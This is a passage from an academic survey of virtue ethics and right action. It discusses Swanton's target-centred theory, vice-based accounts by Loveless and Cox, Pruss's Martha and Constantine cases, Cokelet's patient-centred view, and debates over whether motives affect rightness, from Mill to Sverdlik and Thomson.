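Swanton's main example is an aid worker who works without rest in famine-stricken areas. While the worker is saving lives there, nobody worries whether she loves the people she helps. Benevolence aims simply to relieve their need, so her acts are benevolent, right and even admirable. After several years she comes home depressed, resentful and unable to love or be creative. Her analyst worries about her compulsion to do good and tries to teach her that truly benevolent acts come from love and inner strength. Swanton says that benevolence has a richer target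 in this context and that the worker's continued "knee-jerk" helping is wrong.

The target of benevolence may not have changed. The aid worker is now damaging herself, so her helping may still be benevolent but also be a failure to look after herself. This explanation would also avoid the strange suggestion that bringing people the same food stops being benevolent because she has become unhappy. The donor's case is better evidence that context matters, because a donor's hostility towards the recipients can spoil a personal gift for them.

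Words for vices vary in a similar way. Swanton describes someone who poisons opossums with cyanide because they are destroying trees in New Zealand's forests. One person calls this cruel because of what it does to the animals. Another, who knows how much anguish the poisoner feels, agrees that the poisoning hurts the animals but denies that it is cruel.

### When kindness counts against an act

An act can be virtuous in one respect and vicious in another. Swanton's examples include "just and malicious" and "friendly and unjust". She does not think we can settle such conflicts by adding up fixed weights, because a feature that normally makes acts better may make a particular act worse. She takes this idea from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, but doesn't commit herself to the stronger view that there are no moral principles.

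Her example is Tim, who is at a philosophy conference and badly wants to join a discussion. He notices a lonely stranger from overseas whose English is too poor to take part. Tim gives up the discussion to talk to him. The conversation is difficult and Tim does not enjoy it. The stranger could have made more effort to amuse himself, and Swanton thinks his miserable expression reflects a rather weak and spoiled approach to life. Tim is always making sacrifices like this. He has resolved to protect his own interests more and to let others do their share, but he keeps breaking the resolution. Swanton concludes that the kindness of his act counts against it.

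In her second example, a mother is trying to make her children less obsessed with fairness. The family has a rule that whoever cuts a cake chooses last. Her older son cuts it carelessly and then, without thinking, takes the biggest piece. His younger brother is delighted with the smaller one. Instead of praising the younger boy for his generosity, the mother makes them swap pieces. Her intervention is just, but its justice makes it worse, because it expresses the obsession she wants her children to avoid.

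These examples may show less than Swanton intends. Smith notes in *Target-Centered Virtue Ethics* (2021) that it is unclear whether Tim's act hits the target of kindness or is only kind in the ordinary sense of the word. If a truly kind person would sometimes let a capable adult look after himself, Tim may have missed the target. His case would then not show that hitting a virtue's target can count against an act. Swanton herself separates virtues from the words we use for them. She says that an evasive answer is not "honest" in the ordinary sense, but may still hit the target of the virtue that concerns sharing information.

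Smith also mentions Rebecca Stangl's view that virtue does not always count in favour of an act, but vice always counts against it. On that view, the prosecutor's malice counts against his act, although something else might outweigh it.

### Right, "all right" and wrong

Swanton considers three readings of the claim that a right act is overall virtuous: the act must be the best possible in the circumstances, it need only be good enough, or it need only avoid being overall vicious. She rejects the third because avoiding vice is not enough for virtue. Someone can avoid being mean, for instance, without doing anything generous.

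In 2001 she preferred the first view, and divided acts into three categories:

- *Right* acts are overall virtuous and are the best possible, or tied for best.
- *"All right"* acts fall short of this but are not overall vicious.
- *Wrong* acts are overall vicious.

Swanton therefore uses "right" more narrowly than "not wrong". Acts in her first two categories are permissible, so someone can fail to do what is right without doing anything wrong. She doesn't think calling only the best acts right demands too much of people, because they don't always deserve blame for doing less than the best. They also need not aim directly at the best act, and several acts may be equally good.

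On Swanton's standard, an act can be right even when every option is terrible. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie has to choose which of her children will live. Swanton thinks Sophie may act virtuously overall, because someone can make such a choice in a way that is courageous or cowardly, anguished or callous. Hursthouse instead makes an exception for tragic dilemmas.

Swanton has since relaxed her standard. According to Miller's *Target Centred Virtue Ethics*, a review of her 2021 book, she now holds that an act is right if it hits the targets of the relevant virtues "to a sufficient extent". It does not have to hit the centre of each target and can miss some altogether. For example, a person who lies to a Nazi at the door to protect someone can act rightly without acting honestly.

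Swanton says much less about wrong acts. In the 2021 book she denies that vices have targets, and says that an act is vicious when it fails to hit the target of a relevant virtue seriously enough to be wrong. In 2001, she said only that the policy-maker's disastrous policies were not right, which left room for them to be "all right". But an environmental disaster is a serious failure to achieve what an environmentally friendly person wants, so by the 2021 test the policies seem to be wrong.

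Miller sees no reason why vices should lack targets. A dishonest student can cheat skilfully or clumsily, and a stingy person aims to keep as much as possible. Miller also thinks a serious failure need not be wrong. In an example he takes from Julia Driver, a man refuses to donate a kidney to his dying brother, although the donation would not reduce his own quality of life. Miller thinks the man falls far short of generosity but does nothing wrong. If so, Swanton needs to say more about which failures are wrong, since the size of a failure does not determine whether it is wrong.

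### The four cases

Swanton's account is clearest in the case of the debtor. He owes the money and pays it, so he hits the target of justice. His fear of a lawsuit makes no difference unless the context requires a better motive, and nothing in Ross's description suggests that it does.

The man who saves the child to impress its mother also seems to act rightly. In an emergency, the aim of benevolence is to get the child out of the water, and he does that. His act is not caring, and his plan for the mother may be manipulative, so deciding whether the act is right overall takes some judgment. But it is hard to see how these faults could outweigh saving a child's life. Swanton can therefore call the rescue right without approving of the man.

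Suppose instead that a stranger dives in because he cares about the child, but reaches the child too late. He may have been brave and determined, but he did not achieve what benevolence aims at. If Swanton treats him like the well-meaning policy-maker, she has to say that he did not do the right thing, while the man who cared only about the mother did. She can add that only the stranger deserves praise. Many people would still prefer to say that the stranger did the right thing and failed.

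The malicious prosecutor is harder to judge. He brings a just case against a guilty man, and justice may not require a better motive. His act would then be both just and malicious, and we would have to decide which matters more overall. Most people would probably say the justice does. But Swanton thinks a hidden racist motive can make an act wrong even when the agent respects the other person's rights. She would have to explain why hidden malice towards one man could not do the same. Perhaps racial toleration aims partly at a change of attitude, whereas justice does not aim at goodwill towards defendants. If so, the malice would not make the prosecution unjust, but it could still count against the act in some other respect.

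Ross's point about choosing motives does not settle the question either. If the prosecutor cannot rid himself of malice, a malicious prosecution may be the best act available to him. But on Swanton's 2001 definition a right act must also be overall virtuous, and even the best available act might fail that test. If malice outweighed justice, and dropping the case were vicious too, he would act wrongly whatever he did. Swanton would then face the same problem about "ought" and "can" as Slote.

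Cokelet (2023), in *Competitive virtue ethics and narrow morality*, raises a similar problem with the case of a surgeon whose patient will die without an operation. The surgeon wants to operate only to make money and to hurt the patient, whose race he hates. If he doesn't operate, he will play video games with his son, whom he loves. Cokelet argues that if acts that are vicious overall are wrong, the surgeon may not operate and seems obliged to play with his son instead, which is plainly false.

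Cokelet directs this argument at Stangl's version of the theory, but Swanton's 2001 account also makes overall vicious acts wrong. Swanton can reply that the operation saves the patient's life, so it is beneficent whatever the surgeon intends, and therefore not overall vicious. This is a good reply, but it weakens what she says about racism. If saving a life outweighs the surgeon's racism, a racist motive does not always make an outwardly correct act wrong, and she would have to say when it does.

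Swanton's middle category seems to fit the neighbour who stays out of the charity drive. Joining would probably be more generous than enjoying some trivial pleasure at home, so his refusal is not right by her 2001 standard. But a person can miss the target of generosity without being mean, so the refusal may be "all right". This is consistent with Trianosky's view that the refusal is permissible.

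The neighbour's indifference makes his case difficult. If it makes his refusal callous, and the refusal has nothing virtuous in its favour, then the refusal looks vicious overall and therefore wrong. Tim might be right to decline the same invitation because he had at last decided to protect his own time, but the neighbour has no such reason. By the 2021 test, the neighbour's refusal is wrong only if it falls far enough short of generosity or some other relevant virtue. Missing one charity drive doesn't seem serious, but not caring at all about people in need might be. The answer depends on whether we judge the single refusal or the attitude behind it.

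### Keeping the virtues separate

Nicholas Ryan Smith agrees with Swanton that acts are right because they are overall virtuous, and defended this view in 2018. But in a 2017 article, he argued that she accepts the wrong kind of reasons for calling an act virtuous or vicious in a particular respect. He later summarized the charge as "muddying the aretaic waters", meaning that she lets considerations that belong to one virtue, such as justice, affect whether an act succeeds with respect to another, such as benevolence.

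The problem is easier to see in Swanton's use of Aristotle's *mean*, the idea that virtue lies between too much and too little. Miller quotes her list of what it takes to hit the mean, which includes acting at the right time, for the right reasons, towards the right people and with the right instruments. Suppose a woman feeds a hungry family with stolen money. The theft is a reason to call her act unjust, not less benevolent. Yet if stolen money is not a "right instrument", her act may seem less benevolent than if she had used her own money.

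If Smith is right, malice should not make a prosecution less just unless a bad motive is a failure of justice itself. Otherwise we might count the malice twice, once in judging whether the prosecution is just and again in weighing its justice against its malice. Keeping the virtues separate makes it easier to explain how an act can be right but vicious, because the act can fully succeed in one respect and fail in another, but it doesn't show how much each respect matters.

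Smith also sets a less demanding standard than Swanton did in 2001. As Brunozzi and Brys explain, he calls an act "virtuous enough" with respect to a virtue if it does well enough on enough parts of that virtue's target not to be vicious. An act that is virtuous enough with respect to enough virtues is overall virtuous and therefore right. This makes it easier to explain why ordinary acts such as buying milk are right, as they surely are, even though they hardly show any virtue. It also brings Smith close to the view Swanton rejected, that an act is right as long as it is not overall vicious.

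### Whether targets add anything to Aristotle

Brunozzi and Brys doubt that Swanton and Smith have moved far from other followers of Aristotle. They compare a virtuous act to an archer's shot, using an idea from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. A lucky shot can be accurate without being skilful, but a fully successful shot is accurate because the archer is skilful. If virtuous acts had only to hit a target, we would expect motives to matter no more than skill matters to accuracy. But Swanton counts motives as parts of many targets. Brunozzi and Brys conclude that, like other followers of Aristotle, she assesses acts partly by what they achieve and partly by how people do them.

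They consider the reply that Hursthouse instead explains rightness by what a virtuous person would do. They compare Hursthouse's virtuous person to a Geiger counter, which detects radioactivity but does not cause it. On this view, a virtuous person would do an act because it is already brave or kind. If so, Swanton disagrees with Hursthouse less than she supposes.

This objection is stronger against the claim that Swanton's theory is new than against the theory itself. Even when a target includes a motive, someone can hit it without having a lasting virtue. A usually selfish man who for once helps a stranger out of real concern may do a caring act without acting from a caring character. Swanton can therefore keep Aristotle's distinction. But if most targets include good motives, she cannot make much room for right acts done from bad motives.

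Brunozzi and Brys propose a stricter version based on the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529). On their reading, an act is right if it suits the details of the situation, and the agent's motives do not make it more or less right. In Wang's example, a son acts as a son should by preparing a warm bed for his parents in winter. Wang also thought that students could act rightly without understanding how they had done so.

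On this version, the prosecutor, the debtor and the rescuer could all act rightly, and we would not need to ask whether the context calls for a good motive. But the passages that Brunozzi and Brys cite concern students and admirable people whose understanding was incomplete. Like Aristotle's remarks about learners, they do not directly address malice. Accepting the stricter version also means giving up Swanton's explanation of how an outwardly correct act can be wrong because it is racist.

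### Finding and weighing the targets

Swanton's account has an advantage over Hursthouse's when people have faults to correct. Nieswandt and Hlobil give the example of Ulysses, who cannot resist the song of the sirens and so has his crew tie him to the mast. A perfectly temperate person would not need the ropes. Swanton can say that Ulysses hits the target of prudence, though he cannot hit the target of temperance. The liar who keeps a list of her lies can also act rightly, by achieving the aim of self-improvement.

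But Nieswandt and Hlobil object that Swanton does not explain which virtues are relevant in a given situation or how to combine them into an overall verdict. Both gaps affect the prosecutor's case, where we need to know whether goodwill towards the defendant is relevant and how much it matters. A general formula is unlikely, because Swanton believes that the importance of each feature varies with context. Ross also left people to use their judgment when duties conflict, so the lack of a formula alone is not a reason to prefer his theory to hers. But his theory leaves less to weigh in the prosecutor's case, because it excludes motives.

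In *Christine Swanton, Target Centred Virtue Ethics* (2023), Galvagni asks how people can know which traits are virtues and what their targets are. He thinks Swanton relies heavily on intuitions that her readers may not share, such as when she treats "pathological altruism" as a vice. Tim's case depends on a similar intuition, since someone who admires self-sacrifice may see nothing wrong with his kindness.

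Galvagni finds Swanton's approach more understandable given Swanton's view that an ethical theory should be a map for finding one's way, not an exact picture of the world. Swanton also denies that rightness depends on anyone's private intuitions. She thinks that there are public rules for using words such as "kind" and "caring", but that in difficult cases people may have to work out a full account of what such a word means. To decide whether the prosecutor acts wrongly, people would need to agree on what justice requires of an official who hates the person he is prosecuting.

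## Accounts that begin with wrong action

Slote, Hursthouse and Swanton all begin with something good: a caring motive, a virtuous person or the aim of a virtue. They have trouble saying which acts are wrong, because an act can fall short of something good without being wrong. A few philosophers instead use vice to explain which acts are wrong, and count every other act as right.

### Acts with nothing wrong with them

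Loveless's doctoral dissertation *Principled Virtue* (2018) attaches a rule to each virtue. If justice is a virtue, every unjust act is wrong, and the same holds for temperance and intemperate acts. An act is right if it conflicts with no virtue. Loveless finds the same idea in Gary Watson and a hint of it in Anscombe.

These rules have no exceptions. Loveless imagines a teacher who has a stack of papers to grade on a beautiful day and could toss them and give marks according to where they land. A fair teacher does not weigh the sunshine against the unfairness, because the unfairness alone rules the idea out. Most virtue ethicists reject rules without exceptions. Swanton, for example, thinks even the justice of an act can count against it.

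Loveless's first argument for the rules has four steps:

1. Virtues make people good and vices make them bad.
2. People become vicious by acting viciously, so acts that conflict with a virtue tend to make people bad.
3. Acts that tend to make people bad are bad themselves.
4. An act that is bad in any respect is bad overall, and therefore wrong.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Loveless thinks good and bad are asymmetrical, so that one fault is enough to make an act bad, but an act is good only if it has no faults. This is true of some things, such as a bridge, which is unsafe if even one cable is about to snap. But it isn't true of everything, since a good novel can have a dull chapter. Swanton and Doviak both think an act can be right even if it shows some vice.

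His second argument concerns how people acquire virtues. To become just, someone has to learn to avoid injustice because it is unjust, not because it happens to be disadvantageous that day. Loveless says that a person who has learned this has accepted a rule. This plausibly describes just people, but it does not prove that the rule they accept has no exceptions.

Loveless's account handles ordinary actions well. Opening a can of beans doesn't show much virtue, but there is usually nothing wrong with it, so on his account it is right. If people had to do whatever was best, he says, they could hardly ever watch television, because they could almost always be volunteering instead.

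Loveless's account also handles cases involving people with faults well. In one of his examples, a man who is going away asks a woman to look after something important. She knows she is unreliable, so she tells him to ask someone else. A virtuous person would have agreed and kept the promise, so Hursthouse's formula does not count the woman's refusal as right. Loveless's account counts it as right because no virtue requires people to make promises they expect to break.

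The disadvantage is that when every option conflicts with some virtue, every option is wrong. Loveless doubts that his opponents have shown such conflicts occur.

### Acts that are neither virtuous nor vicious

Damian Cox, one of Slote's critics, later proposed a "vice ethics" of his own in "Vice, Reasons, and Wrongdoing" (2017). He divides acts into those that are virtuous, those that are vicious, and a middle class that are neither. Someone who declines to help, for example, may be selfish, but may also be neither generous nor selfish. As Timpe and Eekhoff (2018) explain in a review of *Virtue's Reasons*, Cox's classes roughly match deontic ones: virtuous acts are supererogatory, vicious acts are forbidden, and acts in the middle class are merely permissible.

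Cox bases this on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A *pro tanto* reason still counts even when other reasons outweigh it. A *prima facie* reason looks like a reason at first, but may turn out not to be one. Cox thinks that people always have a pro tanto reason not to act viciously, but often have only a prima facie reason to act virtuously. This fits Swanton's example of Tim, who keeps giving up his own interests to be kind. He may have no good reason to be kind again, but he would still have a reason not to be cruel.

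In their *Introduction* to the book that contains Cox's chapter, Birondo and Braun take his view to imply that people have *decisive* reason not to act viciously, which is stronger than a pro tanto reason. But they also quote his definition of the right act as the "least vicious of available actions", which allows for cases where someone has to do something vicious to avoid something worse. In such a case Cox can still call one option right, while Loveless has to call them all wrong.

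Cox treats virtuous acts as optional but accepts that the middle class of acts is sometimes empty, in which case the virtuous act is required. This would explain why saving a drowning child is both virtuous and usually a duty. If a man beside a swimming pool can only save a child or callously let it drown, he has to save it, because the alternative is vicious.

Starting from vice may also help Cox avoid his own objection to Slote's theory, that people who used it to decide how to care for others would be thinking about themselves. A woman who wonders whether a remark would be cruel is thinking about the person who would hear it. But if she wonders whether she would be making it *out of* cruelty, she is thinking about herself.

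### Two meanings of "a vicious act"

"A vicious act" can mean an act of a vicious kind or an act that someone does from vice. Framing an innocent man is an unjust kind of act, even if a frightened clerk does it without malice. Prosecuting a guilty man is not a vicious kind of act, but Sidgwick's prosecutor does it from vice.

If wrong acts are acts of a vicious kind, many acts can be both right and vicious. The prosecutor, the debtor and the man who saves a child to impress its mother all act rightly, because prosecuting the guilty, paying debts and saving children conflict with no virtue. If wrong acts are instead those done from vice, no act can be both right and vicious on Loveless's theory, since any vice in the motive makes the act wrong. Cox's theory allows a few such acts, because an act done from vice can still be the least vicious one available.

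Loveless mostly has kinds of act in mind, and he prefers to set aside people's reasons for acting unless the kind of act depends on them. A man who hands over a cheque only because he fears the consequences has still paid his debt, but a man who says "sorry" only to stop someone complaining has not really apologized. Loveless also argues against Slote that a bad motive does not seem enough to explain the evil of genocide.

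But when he discusses generosity, Loveless says that someone can go wrong by giving for the wrong reason, such as to win a person's attention, which is very close to what the rescuer does. If benevolence works the same way, the rescue conflicts with a virtue and is wrong, and so is leaving the child to drown. Swanton could reply that saving a life outweighs the bad motive, but Loveless cannot, because he thinks one conflict with virtue is enough to make an act wrong. To call the rescue right, he needs to say that benevolence, at least in an emergency, does not require a good motive.

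If Cox means acts done from vice, he faces the same problem as Doviak, because his view implies that a prosecutor who hated the defendant enough ought to let him go. If Cox means vicious kinds of act, it makes no difference how much the prosecutor hates the defendant.

The neighbour who stays out of the charity drive is also easier to judge by the kind of act he performs. Spending an evening at home is neither generous nor mean, so it belongs in Cox's middle class of acts. Loveless agrees that spending an evening alone need not be a failing, although he thinks people should be kind whenever they deal with others. But if the neighbour's indifference makes his refusal vicious, both philosophers must say that he acts wrongly, provided he could have done something less vicious. They can accept Trianosky's verdict, that the refusal is callous but permissible, only if "callous" describes the neighbour's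 reasons and not the kind of act he performs.

### Martha and Constantine

In *Wrongness and vice*, a post on his philosophy blog, Pruss (2008) argues that wrongness and vice do not increase together. In one of his examples, Martha hears Patrick insult her husband and, furious, tries to kill Patrick with her fists. She does so in a "fair" way, since he is no weaker than she is and she does not take him by surprise, and she succeeds. In another, Constantine tortures a small reptile that he knows to be harmless.

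Pruss thinks Martha does something worse, because she deliberately kills a human being. Anyone who disagrees can replace the reptile with a ladybug. But he thinks Constantine's act expresses more vice. It is cruel, cowardly and irrational, while Martha shows misguided loyalty and courage as well as excessive anger. Nobody would want Constantine as a friend, but Martha might be a good friend to people who were careful around her.

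His argument is:

1. If virtue and vice determine which acts are wrong, then an act is more wrong the more vice it expresses.
2. Martha's act is more wrong than Constantine's but expresses less vice.
3. So virtue and vice do not determine which acts are wrong.

Pruss also uses the example against the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who, as Pruss reads him, thought we punish acts as evidence of a vicious character. Pruss argues that we would rightly punish Martha more severely than Constantine.

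In the comments below the post, Mike Almeida questions both halves of the second premise. He is not sure whether it is more vicious to be disposed to kill over an insult or to be disposed to torture a defenceless animal for fun. He also suggests that the torture may be more wrong, because Martha thinks she is justified and Constantine does not even consider whether he is. Pruss answers that we can make the two cases alike in this respect by supposing either that both believe they are doing nothing wrong or that both know they are acting wrongly.

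Pruss adds that defending a husband's honour is a better reason for acting than having fun, but it may be a worse reason *for killing a man* than fun is for torturing a reptile. Almeida asks which of these comparisons determines how wrong an act is. The second is more plausible because it takes account of what each agent does to the victim, and it supports Pruss's view that Martha's act is worse. But it also makes her look more vicious. Hurka thinks virtuous people care about things in proportion to their value, and by that standard someone who cares more about an insult than about a man's life has a very serious fault. Martha's loyalty and courage may make her more likeable without making her much less vicious.

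Another commenter, Brandon, questions the first premise. People can express the same vice in acts that are not equally bad. If Constantine would torture human beings given the chance, torturing a reptile expresses his torturer's character, but less fully than torturing a person would. Brandon also thinks virtue ethicists should consider which vices an act tends to create. If Martha made a habit of killing people who insulted her family, she would develop a much worse vice than a tendency to torture animals.

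Pruss rejects the idea that acts are right because they tend to produce virtue. He imagines a student who steals a little money to pay for a class that reliably makes people more virtuous. The theft might produce more virtue than vice, but it would still be wrong. Brandon replies that the class tends to make the student virtuous, while the stealing tends only to make the student worse. Pruss then imagines an ambulance driver whose shortest route passes a billboard that makes people slightly less honest. The driver does nothing wrong by taking that route. Brandon answers that the billboard is part of the driver's surroundings, not of what the driver does.

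This exchange also bears on Loveless's first argument, in which Loveless infers that an act is bad from its tendency to make people bad. Loveless can avoid condemning the ambulance driver only by using Brandon's distinction between the effects of acting in a certain way and the effects of the surroundings.

Brandon's most important reply concerns the two meanings of "a vicious act". If an act is wrong because it is the kind of act a virtuous person would reject, it does not matter how much vice Martha actually expressed. Pruss says he had this sort of theory in mind, on which an act is wrong to the extent that it is the kind of act that flows from vice. But his evidence concerns what Martha's and Constantine's acts reveal about them. Killing someone over an insult can be a worse kind of act than torturing a reptile, even if Martha is the better person.

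Pruss's argument therefore works best against theories that measure an act's wrongness by how much vice the agent shows. If Slote extended his theory to degrees of wrongness, he would have to deny either that Martha's act is worse or that Constantine shows more vice. Theories about vicious kinds of act avoid this objection, but their defenders still have to explain why killing a man is worse than torturing a reptile. The obvious explanation is that a human life matters more than a reptile's pain, which is a fact about the victims, not about vice. A virtue ethicist could also hold that vice determines whether an act is wrong and that something else, such as the harm it does, determines how wrong it is. Martha and Constantine both act wrongly, so their cases do not show that an act can be vicious without being wrong.

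### What a virtuous person would accept

Cokelet calls his view *patient-centred virtue ethics* because it starts with the people an act affects, whom philosophers sometimes call its "patients". To test an act, he imagines virtuous counterparts briefly taking the places of everyone it affects. The act is wrong if at least one of these counterparts would not accept it.

Cokelet uses "wrong" in T. M. Scanlon's narrow sense, which concerns what people owe to each other. Guilt, indignation and blame are normally appropriate responses to such wrongs. Cokelet argues that simply falling short of virtue does not make these responses appropriate. If you visit a sick child in hospital and try to be witty, but only bore the child to sleep, you have not acted as a wittier person would have. People may think a little less of you, but they have no reason to be indignant. Indignation makes more sense if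 even a compassionate and reasonable person in the victim's place would not accept what you did.

The definition would be circular if accepting an act meant judging it permissible, because an act would then be wrong if virtuous people judged it wrong. Cokelet makes two assumptions to avoid this:

- To accept an act is something other than to judge it permissible. It might be a disposition not to object to the act when discussing with others what to do.
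- When virtuous people refuse to accept an act, their reasons do not include the fact that it is wrong.

In Cokelet's example, Jim assaults Sue. If Sue became a sage for a moment, she would not accept the assault, and her reason might be the harm it does her. That harm then *makes* the assault wrong, while its *being* wrong consists in a virtuous person in Sue's place not accepting it. Cokelet can therefore agree with critics who say the assault is wrong because of what it does to Sue and not because of some fact about virtuous people. He still gives virtue a role, because virtuous people would accept some harms and not others.

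The second assumption is harder to keep to in the prosecutor's case. A virtuous person in the defendant's place would probably accept being prosecuted. If asked why, he might say that he deserves it, and Cokelet would have to explain this without saying that punishing him is permissible. Cokelet could say that a virtuous defendant would accept prosecution because he cares about his victims and other people's safety.

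Cokelet applies his definition to the racist surgeon who operates to make money and to hurt the patient. A virtuous patient would not approve of the surgeon's motives but would presumably accept the operation, which is needed to save the patient's life, so the operation is permissible. Cokelet mentions Sidgwick's prosecutor as an alternative for readers who judge the surgeon differently, and the same reasoning seems to apply. A virtuous defendant could object to the prosecutor's malice and still accept the prosecution. He would not accept insults or unfair tactics, so those would be wrong. The defendant's victims would not accept the prosecutor dropping the case, so the prosecutor has one permissible option and does not face the dilemma that Slote's theory creates.

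Das's rescuer is easier to judge. Cokelet says that a virtuous person drowning in a pond would have too much self-respect to accept being left there because a passer-by wanted to keep his expensive shoes dry. But a virtuous person stuck in front of a train would accept that a bystander did not risk his own life to help. Das's rescuer, at the swimming pool, runs no such risk, so he has to save the child, and a virtuous person in the child's place would accept the rescue whatever his motive. The rescue also affects the mother, and a virtuous person in her place would want the child saved but might not accept the man's later attempts to manipulate her. If she would not, the manipulation would be wrong even though the rescue was right.

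These verdicts depend on separating what someone does from why they do it. A patient whose life is at stake has an overwhelming reason to accept the operation, but the motive might matter more if the benefit were small. For example, a virtuous guest might refuse a dinner invitation from someone who secretly despised people of her race. Cokelet allows for this because he does not claim that motives never affect whether an act is permissible.

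Refusals like the neighbour's are more difficult. Cokelet describes a business owner whose employees have agreed to work on holidays but ask for Christmas off. The owner would lose almost nothing by agreeing, but he greedily refuses. Cokelet thinks the refusal is vicious overall but permissible, because if the owner had agreed, the employees should have been grateful for something he did not owe them. By Cokelet's definition, virtuous employees would then have to accept the refusal. But if accepting it means not raising an objection with the owner, it is not clear that they would. A virtuous employee could reasonably say, "You would lose nothing by this, and our children want us at home." To keep his verdict, Cokelet has to say that refusing to accept something takes more than objecting to it, such as demanding that the owner change his mind. The charity's organizers could likewise be disappointed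 in the neighbour without demanding that he join.

By Cokelet's definition, Martha clearly acts wrongly, because a virtuous person in Patrick's place would not accept being killed over an insult, however loyal Martha was to her husband. Constantine's case is harder to judge because his victim is a reptile, and it is difficult to imagine what a virtuous reptile would accept. Cokelet leaves open whether people can owe anything to animals in the narrow sense. If they cannot, and the torture affects nobody else, Constantine is cruel but does nothing wrong in that sense, which many people would find hard to believe.

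## Whether a bad motive can make an act wrong

Cokelet can permit the racist surgeon's operation because he judges what the surgeon does separately from the surgeon's motive. The best-known defence of this separation is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill says that a man who saves someone from drowning acts rightly, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. He also says that a man who betrays a friend's trust acts wrongly, even to serve another friend to whom he owes more. Mill thinks we can learn a good deal about a person from his motive, but that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the act.

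### The tyrant's rescue

The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies objected with a different example of a rescue. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls him out to torture him. Davies doubted that calling this a morally right action would make anything clearer.

Mill replied in a footnote to a later edition. He agreed that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer, but said that their motives were not the only difference, because "the act itself is different". The tyrant's rescue is only the first step in an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. Mill defined an intention as what the agent wills to do, and a motive as the feeling that makes him will it. He held that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, and that a motive makes no difference to whether an act is right if it makes no difference to what the agent does.

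This fits the malicious prosecutor and the frightened debtor well. Malice and fear are feelings. The prosecutor intends to convict a guilty man and the debtor intends to pay a debt, and better men in their place would intend the same.

The footnote is less clear about where an act ends. Dancy (2000) discusses several interpretations in *Mill's Puzzling Footnote*. If the torture is part of the tyrant's act, then the planned seduction may be part of what Das's rescuer does. Mill could still call that act right, since saving a child and then manipulating its mother is much better than letting the child drown. But if the tyrant dies of a heart attack on the beach, all he has done is pull a man out of the water. Mill then has to say either that this was wrong because of what the tyrant meant to do next, or that it was right after all. The tyrant example is also a poor test of whether motives matter,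 because his plan would leave his enemy worse off than drowning would. Anyone who judges acts by their expected results can condemn the rescue without mentioning the tyrant's cruelty.

### Sverdlik's handshake

Mill allows that a motive would matter if it made a difference to the act. Steven Sverdlik thinks that it sometimes does. He has defended this view since his article *Motive and Rightness* (1996) and developed it in a 2011 book of the same title. He claims that the same type of act can be permissible from one motive and wrong from another, because of the difference in motive. Pendergraft's review of the book, also titled *Motive and Rightness*, describes the example of refusing to shake someone's hand, which is normally permissible but seems wrong if done out of racism.

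Sverdlik explains such cases through consequences. Motives guide people while they act, so people with different motives usually do the same thing in slightly different ways. A man who kills out of greed will take the victim's wallet, which a man who kills for revenge may leave behind. Other people also care why someone acted, so a favour done from affection pleases them more than the same favour done from self-interest.

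In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik gives an example in which numbers stand for units of happiness. One granddaughter visits her grandmother because she enjoys playing cards with her. Another dislikes the visits and goes only from a sense of duty, and her grandmother can tell.

| What happens | Granddaughter | Grandmother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
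| The card player visits | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The card player stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| The dutiful one visits | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| The dutiful one stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |

A utilitarian should conclude that the card player acts rightly by visiting and that the dutiful granddaughter acts wrongly. Sverdlik adds that she may still owe her grandmother something else, such as an affectionate card.

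The numbers do not show that the granddaughter's motive alone makes the visit wrong. Her grandmother is equally unhappy either way, so staying away is better only because the granddaughter enjoys herself elsewhere. If she hid her feelings well enough for her grandmother to gain 10 units, visiting would produce a total of 5, the same as staying away. "Weak motivism" is Van Zyl's name for the view that a change of motive alone can sometimes make a right act wrong. Van Zyl argues that the cases that seem to support this view have other explanations, and the explanation here is that both of them are miserable during the visit.

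The example also does little to support the view that vice makes acts wrong. Sverdlik calls the dutiful visit wrong, but a sense of duty is not a vice. On his account, motives matter because of their effects, whether or not they are bad.

Sverdlik's explanation has a problem when nobody can detect the bad motive. Suppose the racist convincingly says he has a cold, and the other person goes away content. Pendergraft points out that the explanation then gives no reason to call the refusal wrong, and that Sverdlik admits this is a drawback. Swanton, by contrast, thinks a racist motive can make an act wrong even if nobody detects it.

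A consequentialist could avoid the problem by treating motives as good or bad in themselves. If an act would produce 10 units of good and the alternative 12, a motive worth 3 units raises the act's total to 13 and makes it right. A hidden racist motive could count against the refusal in the same way. But it would make the refusal wrong only if the options were otherwise close in value, as in Hurka's theory. Sverdlik finds this sort of view less plausible than his own.

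Sverdlik thinks motives matter only rarely, mainly in personal gestures. He accepts Mill's claim that saving someone from drowning is right whatever the motive, and he finds it hard to see how a desire for revenge could make it wrong to tell the police where a fugitive is hiding. So he would agree with most people about Das's rescuer, and probably about the prosecutor.

### The doctor who wants revenge

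Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that philosophers who let intentions decide whether an act is permissible have confused that question with what the act shows about the person doing it. *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* (Cavanaugh 2016) quotes her 1999 example of a dying patient in great pain who desperately wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. The only available doctor hates him and would give him the drug as revenge. Thomson says that the doctor's reason shows something morally bad about her but doesn't make it impermissible for her to inject the drug. If it did, the patient would have to go on suffering because his doctor was spiteful.

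Thomson is arguing against the *doctrine of double effect*, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, quotes another of her arguments against it. A pilot asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to tell him to look inward to find out whether he would be aiming at the target or the children. In her view, the answer depends on facts about the world, such as what the bombs would destroy.

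T. M. Scanlon defends a similar view in *Intention and Permissibility*, his symposium with Dancy. People who are deciding what to do need to know the reasons for and against each option. Afterwards, a critic can also ask how well they responded to those reasons. Suppose a man breaks a promise because he will make money by doing so. The critic can rightly fault him for thinking the money was a good enough reason, but breaking the promise was wrong because he had promised, not because he was thinking about money. We can find plenty to criticize in the prosecutor's reasoning too, but the reasons themselves still favour prosecuting.

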